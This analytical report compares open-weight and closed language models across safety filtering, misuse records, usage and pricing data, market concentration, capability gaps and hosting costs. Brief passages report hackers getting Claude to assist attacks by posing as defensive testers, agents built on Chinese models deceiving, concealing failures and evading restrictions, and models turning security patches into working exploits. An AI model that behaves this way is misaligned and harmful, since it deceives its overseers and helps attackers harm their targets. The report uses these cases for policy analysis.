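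Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science can give lasting protection, while filtering out rude text or examples of compliance with harmful requests does not. Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much the same skills, and a coding model without them would be a poor product. Filtering is therefore more promising against pandemics, where Amodei thinks attackers have the greater advantage, than against the cyberattacks that dominate the tests of GLM-5.3.

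Modular training, an approach associated with Anthropic and the software firm AE Studio, aims to keep a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject mostly in one separable part of the weights. The developer can then publish the model without that part and offer the complete version to vetted laboratories, without having to train one model on filtered text and another on everything. The approach works only to the extent that the knowledge stays in its own part. Because subjects overlap, a model without its virology module may still have learned a lot about virology from ordinary medicine. Developers can check for this as O'Brien and colleagues did, by measuring how much effort it takes to train the missing ability back in.

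Casper and colleagues also discuss training that makes weights harder to tamper with, and "unlearning", which is meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. Özcan and colleagues note that critics say such methods either damage useful abilities or fail under attack, but they think it is too early to dismiss the methods.

Other tools work from outside the model. Mistral's Shieldstral, for instance, is a small open-weight model that screens text and images against written rules. A host with thousands of customers could use it to block most casual misuse, but anyone running their own copy of the main model can leave the filter off.

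### From the laboratory to actual misuse

A laboratory test can overstate or understate the risk from a model because it only shows what the model can do under the conditions the tester set. The simulated network that K3 broke into had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route through it that its designers had deliberately included. Real networks are usually harder to break into, but real attackers can combine several models, work for months and choose the weakest of many targets.

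Tests are also better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that, even after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had similar hacking ability, but that doesn't mean they are equally good at biology.

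Records of real misuse would be more informative than another benchmark, but they are patchy. The clearest harm from open weights so far involves images. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For language models, they cite versions fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. These versions prove there is demand, but their availability online doesn't show that anyone has been harmed.

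Closed models have a longer public record of use in serious attacks than open-weight models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The hackers had got the model to comply by presenting the work as defensive testing. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the targets.

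The break-in at Hugging Face also involved a closed developer's models, although no customer was misusing them. The Straits Times reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting that agents built on Chinese models had engaged in deception, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control.

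These cases do not show that closed models are more dangerous than open-weight ones. Anthropic knows about the 2025 attacks because every request passed through its machines. If the same hackers had used a private copy of GLM-5.3, no developer would have seen the requests, and investigators might never have learned which model wrote the code, or even that a model was involved. Closed models may also appear in more attacks because they have been the strongest available. For a fair comparison, investigators would have to start from the victims and work back to the tools, but attackers would often have left no trace of the model they used.

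## Usage and price records

Companies that pass customers' requests on to models have records of which models people pay for, whereas investigators seldom learn which model an attacker used. Economists have used these companies' records to study why so many customers paid for closed models in 2025 when cheaper open-weight ones seemed almost as good.

### What OpenRouter records

OpenRouter gives a customer one account, one bill and one request format for hundreds of models. Each request specifies a model, and OpenRouter forwards the request to a host that offers it, favouring cheap hosts by default. OpenRouter charges the hosts' own prices, plus a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit. By November 2025 it served more than 4 million developers, according to Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025).

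OpenRouter's customers can try another model by changing a line of code. They still have to retest their prompts, but they don't need a new contract or interface. Many probably chose OpenRouter to compare models. YipitData (2026), which sells market data, found that OpenRouter's users moved to cheaper models much faster than other customers did.

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market. Its records leave out companies that buy directly from a developer or run a model on their own machines. They are good evidence of what customers do when switching is easy, but a poor guide to a developer's market share.

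### A saving that customers left alone

Nagle and Yue collected OpenRouter's daily figures from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and brought in 96% of the revenue, at roughly six times the price of open-weight models. (Average input prices that summer were $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open-weight models, a ratio of about eight.) Open-weight models scored about 90% as high as closed models on a test of graduate-level science. Among models with similar prices and test scores, the open-weight ones were used 63% to 88% less.

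To estimate what customers could have saved, Nagle and Yue looked for an open-weight model that cost less and scored higher on a given test than each closed model in each week from June to August. When they found one, they assumed all of the closed model's traffic moved to it, and otherwise they left the traffic where it was. Qwen 235B, for example, scored 75% on the science questions and cost $0.18 per million input tokens, while GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.

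Repeating this with four tests and three ways of choosing among open-weight models when several were better gave a median saving of 70.6% of total customer spending on OpenRouter. The same percentage of the estimated $35.1 billion spent across the whole market in 2025 would be $24.8 billion.

The last step is the least reliable. It assumes that customers everywhere buy the same mix of models as OpenRouter's users, and the 35.1 billion comes from extrapolating an estimate for the first half of the year on the assumption of exponential growth. Other estimates of the market and the saving give results from 20.1 to 48.3 billion. Closed developers would probably also cut their prices if most of their customers began to leave. Much of the saving would be revenue lost by those developers, so the figure describes a gain to customers more than to the economy.

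Nagle and Yue also estimated that if open-weight models disappeared, their users would have to pay only 0.35 to 1.23 billion dollars more a year, partly because some closed models are cheap too. Some customers of expensive closed models could therefore have saved money by switching to a newer closed model. They may not have noticed that option, which has little to do with whether anyone publishes weights.

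### Switching costs, trust or quality

Switching costs could explain some of the preference for closed models. In the earlier price example, changing models cost 60,000 dollars. A company that sent GPT-4.1 a billion input tokens a month would have saved about 1,800 dollars a month on those tokens by moving to Qwen, and would have taken almost three years to recover that cost. A company that sent a hundred billion would have recovered it in ten days. Switching costs are therefore a good explanation of why small customers prefer closed models, but a weak one for the largest customers.

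Trust could matter to companies of any size. A company may want a supplier it can sue, or may avoid Chinese models. Some of this caution is mistaken. Nagle and Yue met organisations that feared foreign agents could intercept their questions even if they ran a foreign model on their own machines.

The closed models may also have been better in ways the tests missed. In later tests by the American government, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 nearly matched the best closed models on science questions but fell far behind on long programming tasks. A customer who bought models for programming could have had good reason to ignore the science scores.

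Nagle and Yue could not separate these explanations, and they describe the 24.8 billion as the value customers implicitly place on everything other than price and test scores. One way to separate the explanations would be to look at customers with no earlier model, whose choices can be affected by distrust and hidden differences in quality but not by switching costs.

### Turnover and response to price

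In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues combined OpenRouter's figures with records of firms that use Microsoft's cloud. Two of the four researchers work for Microsoft and one works for Amazon. They found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same score on a composite of tests, yet never had more than 30% of the traffic.

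They also found rapid turnover. The ten most-used models in December 2025 had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in the year. This is evidence against strong lock-in to a particular model, but customers may still be attached to a developer. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet, for instance, took traffic mainly from older versions of Sonnet.

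More than half of the firms in Microsoft's records used only one model in any given month. Most of those that used several still sent over 90% of their traffic to one. Customers seem to move from one main model to the next and experiment some with others, but rarely divide their work between models.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that raises its price for a model by 10% loses a little over 10% of its traffic for that model. That is surprisingly little, given that other hosts offer the same weights, but hosts differ in more than price. About one in seven, for example, took more than five times as long to respond as the quickest host of the same model. A host can therefore charge somewhat more than the earlier example of two identical hosts implies.

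Customers seem even less willing to switch between open-weight and closed models. Lisk (2026) estimated from 27 weeks of OpenRouter data that when one model's price rises by 10%, use of another model in the same group rises by about 1.3%, while use of a model in the other group rises by less than 0.1%. But Lisk sorted the models into open and closed before making these estimates, so another grouping, such as cheap and expensive, might fit the data equally well.

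A more direct test came in 2026, when OpenAI discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August and kept the third, Sol, at full price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra rose 5.6 times and of Luna 13.8 times, against 1.1 times for Sol. Most of the gain in share came from other developers' models. Nearly a third of the people who tried a discounted model kept using it. Many customers could evidently switch developers within days for a lower price, and most of them could leave again.

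Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic in *State of AI* and found that some models have a group of early users who stay far longer than those who arrive later. They call this the "Glass Slipper" effect and attribute it to a lasting fit between a new model and what those users needed. But early users have had the longest time to build software around the model, so switching costs could produce the same pattern. The researchers work for OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenRouter.

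### Open-weight models take the lead

By late 2025 open-weight models had about a third of OpenRouter's traffic. Aubakirova and colleagues described a balance with open-weight models at roughly 30%, but it lasted only a few months. Chinese models overtook American ones for good around 19 March 2026, after a wave of cheap and capable releases, according to Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026). By the start of June, open-weight models had 69.1% of the traffic attributable to a named model, according to Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026). Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that the five most-used models in July were all Chinese and open-weight.

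Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in one week of January 2026 and 23% in a week of July. Their traffic still almost tripled, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, while traffic to all other models grew about sixteenfold.

The latest figures cover the week to 22 November, when traffic reached 210 trillion tokens. Six of the top nine models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion, while the three American ones handled 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 alone had 31% of all traffic.

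Token counts can exaggerate the change. An agent that rereads a long file at every step uses far more tokens than a person asking a short question. Open-weight models led in tokens but not in requests, according to Mozilla's figures in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Giveaways can also inflate the count, as Dataconomy notes of MiniMax M2.5, but they don't explain the reversal, since Journal du Net calculates that free Chinese models account for only about 10% of the traffic.

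Money has moved much less than tokens. The software company Vercel runs a similar service, AI Gateway, and publishes what customers spend there as well as what they use. The June figures below come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026), those for August from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and those for September from Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*:

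| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | 71% | About 23% |

In August, closed models accounted for 44% of tokens and 86% of spending, so a token from a closed model cost about eight times as much as one from an open-weight model. The September figures give the same ratio. The average price gap was about as wide as in 2025, although open-weight models now handled a much larger share of tokens.

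### Comparing prices fairly

People use open-weight and closed models for different jobs, and prices vary widely within each group, so an average price gap of eight to one doesn't mean a customer can get the same work done for an eighth of the price. Tunguz (2026) found that in July 2026 the median open-weight model near the frontier cost only about 15% less than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less.

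Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Taboga compares what it cost to run one full set of tests with several models:

| Model | Weights | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the full set of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 |
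| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 |

K3's launch price for output was half of Sol's, but running the tests on K3 cost only 29% less because it produced about twice as much output as the median model. K3 was also the slowest of the five models. Grok 4.5, a closed model, was the cheapest. A customer who wants to save money should therefore compare the cost of finished tasks, and may find that a closed model costs less.

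### Lock-in after the reversal

The reversal in OpenRouter's traffic makes lock-in a much weaker explanation for why its customers passed up an apparent saving of 70% in 2025. Less than a year after Nagle and Yue's data ended, open-weight models had more than two-thirds of the traffic. The work of rewriting and retesting is unlikely to have fallen sharply in that time, but the models had improved a great deal. Differences in quality that the tests missed, or customers who were slow to notice better offers, probably explain more of the 2025 preference for closed models.

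The totals don't rule out lock-in, though, because cheap newcomers can grow by winning customers who have no supplier yet. OpenRouter's traffic grew almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and closed models' traffic grew too. New customers and new uses could account for the whole reversal even if no existing customers left.

Settling this requires records that follow individual customers, and Vercel's come closest. Within a month of a model's peak, three in four teams that had used it had switched to another model, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines*, which covers Vercel's November report. Six in ten changed developer. By contrast, few of the programmers in Kim's study of public code moved to another provider. Clubic points out that Vercel's customers use a tool designed for easy switching, which probably explains some of the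 difference.

Even on Vercel's gateway, some customers who changed models stayed with the same developer. TechCentral.ie reports that nine in ten teams using Claude Fable 5 cut back in August, and that more of them moved to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than to other models. Anthropic still took 64% of all spending that month. The teams that moved to Opus 5 may have stayed with Anthropic because their prompts carried over, or because Opus 5 was the best value.

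Most spending on language models happens outside the marketplace. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), based on the spending of American businesses that use Ramp's payment services, finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Customers that large have the most to gain from a cheaper model, and Taboga cites reports that one heavy user, the start-up Lindy, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But a big company with its own contract, security reviews and trained staff faces switching costs that a marketplace removes. The usage records are good evidence against strong lock-in among marketplace customers, but they reveal little about lock-in at such companies.

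### Concentration by spending and by tokens

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The sum of the squared shares, a standard measure of market concentration, is between 2,770 and 2,914, depending on how the remaining 12% was divided. Four equal firms would give 2,500 and three would give 3,333, so the market was about as concentrated as one with three or four equal firms.

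Menlo has invested in Anthropic, the firm it ranked first, and in OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue's data allow a more independent calculation. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic received 62% of customers' spending on OpenRouter's ten leading developers ($2.70 million of $4.34 million). Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) gives similar spending shares for April 2026.

| Market | Largest shares | Index |
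|---|---|---|
| Business spending, end of 2025 (Menlo) | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 to 2,914 |
| OpenRouter revenue, September 2025 | Anthropic 62%, Google 19%, OpenAI 8%, xAI 8% | About 4,370 |
| Vercel spending, April 2026 | Anthropic 61%, Google 21%, OpenAI 12% | 4,306 to 4,342 |
| Vercel spending, November 2026 report | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 15% | At least 1,249 |
| OpenRouter tokens, November 2026 | DeepSeek at least 38% | At least 1,520 |

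Both marketplaces looked more concentrated than Menlo's wider market, so Menlo's figures do not appear to exaggerate Anthropic's lead. The November report suggests a large change on Vercel's gateway. If no other developer outsold Anthropic there, the index cannot have been above about 2,710, far below April's figure. Anthropic's share halved within a few months of August, so quickly that Vercel may also have changed what it counts.

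DeepSeek's share of tokens in the last row is about as large as Anthropic's share of spending in Menlo's estimate, but many hosts can sell DeepSeek's open-weight models, and DeepSeek can't raise the prices those hosts charge. An index based on developers therefore overstates how dependent DeepSeek's customers are, although they still depend on DeepSeek for the next model.

Shares also change too quickly for a single index to mean much. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*, 81% of the tokens on its gateway in July went to models that had not been there six months earlier. A developer with 60% of spending and a three-month lead has less power over its customers than one with the same share and no foreseeable rival.

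### What investors expected

A company's share price depends on the profits investors expect, so it can show whether they think a release will bring more competition. Suppose a developer is worth 100 million dollars, and a rival publishes a strong model. If investors now see an even chance that the developer's profits will be permanently 20% lower, its value falls to 90 million dollars. A guaranteed, permanent 10% drop in profits would have the same effect, so the fall in value alone doesn't show which outcome investors expected. A release that everyone expected may not move the price at all.

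Taboga compared how prices changed around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3:

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI) | No data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No data | −1.8% |

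The American market fell equally in both periods, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek reported very low training costs for R1, and investors seem to have concluded that developers would need fewer chips. K3 was priced close to the leading closed models, so its release was no reason to expect lower demand for chips. It was a new competitor for companies that sold models of similar strength and little else. Z.ai had the top-ranked open-weight model until K3 appeared. Alibaba and Tencent also publish models, but they have large businesses in other fields, and their shares barely moved.

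This fits the worry that open releases hurt medium-sized developers more than the largest ones. The companies that lost most had themselves published open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic lost less, although their figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where thin trading can make prices unreliable.

Taboga does not claim that the releases caused these changes. Both periods were during an earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran and to a wider fall in chip shares. These events could explain much of the overall market's fall, but they less easily explain why Z.ai lost a third of its value while Alibaba's value barely changed.

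Investors can also be wrong. Their reaction to R1 implied that Nvidia's revenue would fall, but its quarterly revenue rose from 44 billion dollars in the spring of 2025 to 82 billion a year later. Four months after K3's debut, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash was the third most-used model on OpenRouter.

Bond prices might reveal expectations about the whole economy. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examined 23 open-weight and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. In the 15 trading days before and after a typical closed release, long-term interest rates on American government debt fell by about 0.1 percentage points. Around a typical open-weight release, they rose by about as much. In theory, long-term rates rise when people expect faster growth or a higher chance of catastrophe, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be richer or think they may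 not survive. The rise around open-weight releases could therefore be good or bad news for supporters of open release. Companies that borrow to build their own computing systems around open-weight models could also push rates up.

The result is too fragile to support any of these interpretations. The 47 windows total more than 1,400 trading days, about twice as many as the whole period had, so an average day falls into two windows. Björkegren tries to correct for the overlap and finds the difference between open and closed releases more reliable than the rise around open ones. He also accepts that developers might have released the two kinds of model at systematically different times for unrelated reasons.

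## How far released weights spread capability

Researchers measure the capability gap as the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. A long gap gives defenders time to prepare and closed developers time to recover their training costs. Investors who sold shares after a release were betting on how long the gap would be.

### Dating a score

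One measure of the gap between open-weight and closed models is the time between an open-weight model's release and the date a closed model first matched its score on a test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on it in June 2026, level with GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 already had 60. The method shows how long ago a closed model reached GLM-5.2's level, but not how long an open-weight model would take to reach 60.

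Other testers reached different results for the same model. The British government's AI Security Institute compared it with closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it roughly matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
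| Hacking ability overall (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The model and its release date are the same in every row, so the difference comes entirely from the tests. Each of AISI's short tasks needs one skill, such as reverse-engineering a program, and the model gets five attempts. The network attack needs 32 steps in the right order. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long plan.

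Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers train harder towards the public ones. An index built mostly from public tests will therefore make the gap between open and closed models look shorter than it is.

The rule for treating two scores as equal can add months to the measured gap between open-weight and closed models. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with 151.6 points on Epoch AI's index, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. On those scores, K2.6 was at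 least five months behind. But each score is uncertain by several points, so Epoch AI's main rule probably treats the two models as level, which shortens the gap.

Unreleased models also make the measured gap too short. If a laboratory finishes a model in January and starts selling it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August, outsiders will record a gap of four months, although the real gap was seven.

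### Why the estimates disagree

In July, AISI's overall estimate was that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking, based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's own hacking index. GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so it seems odd that the estimated gap didn't shrink.

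The two groups' estimates differ partly because they used different tests. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build working attacks. The estimates also differ because closed models jumped ahead in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. GLM-5.2 had matched models from before that jump, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat it. The gap was smaller on one benchmark, ExploitBench, where Anthropic's tests showed GLM-5.3 coming close to Mythos Preview about four months after that model appeared.

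Raschka's December estimates of how far open-weight models lag closed ones, three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro and six for Amazon's Ergo, measure general ability. He compares each open-weight model only with closed models the public could already use, and he uses only the first version of one index so that changes to the tests don't shift old scores. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither it nor the closed model it had matched had changed. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a measurement taken just after a release shows a smaller gap than one taken just before the next.

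By this method, the original Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release. Counting back 95 days from 27 July gives 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model was at least four months behind and most likely six, because it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical work.

Three months is therefore near the low end of reasonable estimates for general ability. For hacking, defenders would do better to use AISI's and Epoch AI's figures and plan for the shorter end of that range.

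The general gap between open-weight and closed models shows no clear sign of closing. Epoch AI put the average gap at three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than in early 2026. Mozilla measures the gap in percentage points across benchmarks. Business Standard reports that it fell from 8 points in January 2024 to almost zero in February 2025, then widened to 3.3 points.

A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in what the models can do. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 earned 32% while the top American models averaged 76%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. AISI later built a harder simulated company network with no deliberately planted route through it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's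 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI intended. An open-weight model level with Sol would be one generation behind the Astra models, which on this test was enough to fail every time.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Even after an open-weight model has caught up, someone still has to run it. Moonshot stores most of K3's 2.8 trillion weights in four bits (half a byte) each. At that size, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, but scaling factors and some parts stored more precisely bring the download to 1.56 terabytes.

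NVIDIA (2026) tested K3 on eight of its GB300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each, or about 2.3 terabytes in total. The weights leave roughly 0.7 terabytes of that for the text the model is working on. K3 uses only 104 billion weights for any one token, about one in 27. This saves a lot of computation but hardly any memory, because the next token may need different weights, so all of them have to stay in memory.

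Suppose a GB300 rents for $6 an hour. Eight would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. If each cost $50,000 to buy, including a share of the server, all eight would cost $400,000 before electricity, or a little over 11 months' rent. At the higher estimate of 64 chips, the rent would be about $280,000 a month.

| Way of using a model | Memory for the weights | Monthly cost at 6 dollars per chip-hour |
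|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on eight rented chips | 1.56 terabytes | About $35,000 |
| Inkling-Small, compressed, on one rented chip | At least 180 gigabytes | About $4,400 |
| Muse Glimmer at four bits, on a good gaming card | About 15 gigabytes | No rent |
| Kimi K3 from a host, paid by the token | None | $2,200 to $6,000 for the firm in the earlier example |

The firm in the last row would need about six times as much traffic before renting eight chips cost less than paying K3's launch price, and 16 times as much before it cost less than the busiest listing on OpenRouter. Few customers will run K3 themselves to save money, but a bank might do it to keep its data private.

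Compression helps less than it did with older models. Engineers often compress a model from 16-bit to four-bit weights after training, with some loss of quality. Moonshot trained K3 to work with four-bit weights in the later stages of its training, so little of that saving remains. Compressing it to two bits would reduce the weights to about 0.7 terabytes, which would still require three chips, and would probably make its answers worse.

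Smaller models are cheaper but less capable. Tom's Hardware, citing Mozilla's figures, reports that the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below. Both shortfalls are larger than a four-month gap would suggest, so the usual estimates are too optimistic for anyone who wants to run a frontier-level model on their own hardware. They may not have to wait very long, though, because work from August 2025 listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less.

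### What an attack costs

Criminals can also rent models. AISI calculated the cost of a 100-million-token attempt on its simulated networks. An attempt costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Claude attempt costs as much as about 71 DeepSeek attempts.

Those prices are for attempts, whether or not they succeed, and the cheaper models got less far. Making 71 attempts helps a great deal if a model succeeds occasionally, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so the real cost may differ.

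Epoch AI's October work with GLM-5.3 is closer to a real attack. Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox security fix before users receive the update, and anyone who reads the code can work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

An attacker who pays a host by the token sends it requests that it could notice and block. Renting the eight chips instead would cost about 1,150 dollars a day at the rate assumed above, and the company that owns the machines would normally not see what the model was doing. A ransomware gang could afford to run a private copy of a near-frontier model this way, though a bored teenager could not.

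### Training, hosting and using

People who argue about whether AI is concentrated may be talking about who trains frontier models, who hosts them or who uses them. Open weights affect each differently.

Released weights spread the ability to train frontier models least, because training the next one still takes a very large number of chips. But other companies can use published weights to skip the most expensive stage and do only the later training, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-run gap between open and closed models as more a matter of economics than of ability.

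Hosting is where open weights make the clearest difference. K3 attracted 20 providers on OpenRouter even with a licence that restricts large hosts.

How far open weights spread use is harder to judge, because closed models are already very widely used. Open weights add use that no developer can refuse, monitor or end, whether the user is a bank or an attacker.

Widder, West and Whittaker argue in *Open (for Business)* that publishing a model does not by itself disperse power, because a few large companies still hold the computing power, data and skilled staff needed to build and run AI at scale. For example, a company with 8,000 suitable chips can run a thousand copies of K3 at once, while a university with the same weights but only eight chips can run one.

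The best reply is that most people don't need to own computing power as long as they can rent it from competing sellers. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, says in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* that nobody runs these models on their own devices, and that the firms that run them for others are doing well. A small business can rent computing power for an afternoon at 48 dollars an hour. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can refuse customers who are able to pay.

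This reply works for hosting and ordinary use, but much less well for training or for a future in which power depends on how many copies of a model somebody can run. It also assumes that customers have the staff to run a model. Business Standard reports Mozilla's finding that 73% of large enterprises had adopted closed AI and 57% open models, and that the main obstacle was deploying and managing the models.

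### Who publishes the weights

Even when many companies host open-weight models, the market can still depend on the few developers that release them. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 as the two strongest open-weight models, followed by models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. All four developers are Chinese. The analyst firm RedMonk found in September that almost all of the largest and most capable open-weight models were Chinese, with exceptions such as Thinking Machines' Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

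Interconnects calls adoption of open-weight models "brutally concentrated", although far more developers publish them than sell leading closed models. Alibaba's Qwen passed a billion downloads on Hugging Face by March 2026, as Technically reports, and had 153.6 million in February alone, more than the next eight competitors combined.

Download counts are only a rough measure of how much a model is used. A company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while a programmer's automated tests may download one small model a hundred times a day. Qwen comes in many small sizes suited to such testing, so its total exaggerates its share of serious work. The counts also leave out everyone who uses a model through a hosting service.

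Dependence on Chinese publishers is milder than lock-in to a closed developer, because no one can take back a downloaded copy of Qwen. But the Chinese government could discourage its companies from publishing the next generation, and customers everywhere would then have to rely on much weaker American alternatives. RedMonk notes that a state fund of about 8 billion dollars supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which gives the government some influence over all four.

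### Catching up by distillation

Distillation is one way for followers to narrow the gap. Suppose a developer has a large model that is poor at long programming tasks. It could let the model try thousands of approaches and reward the few that work, which takes a lot of computing power. Or it could buy a leading model's successful solutions and train on those. The second way is cheaper because the leader has already run the failed attempts.

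Distillation works only if the follower's own model is large enough to learn what the leader's answers contain, and it can't start until the leader's model is on sale. A laboratory that keeps its best model private for six months therefore prevents anyone except thieves or insiders from distilling it during that time.

The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

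The blogger thezvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3's performance but is "nothing close to the whole story". K3 was the largest open-weight model so far, and size alone would make it better. Its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was also exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, with no sudden jump that copying from Claude Fable would explain. The trend argument is weaker than it looks, because earlier Chinese developers may also have distilled American models, in which case the trend already includes the benefit. According to Big Technology, the policy analyst Dean Ball also thinks distillation alone can't explain K3's performance.

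Outsiders can't tell from a model's weights how much it gained from training on a leading closed model's answers. NVIDIA's page for Moonshot's K3 lists both the size of the training data and the collection method as undisclosed. Researchers could test the effect properly by training two copies of the same base model, one with the leading model's answers and one without, and comparing them. Failing that, they could watch whether the gap between open and closed models widens after closed developers get better at blocking bulk collection of their models' answers.

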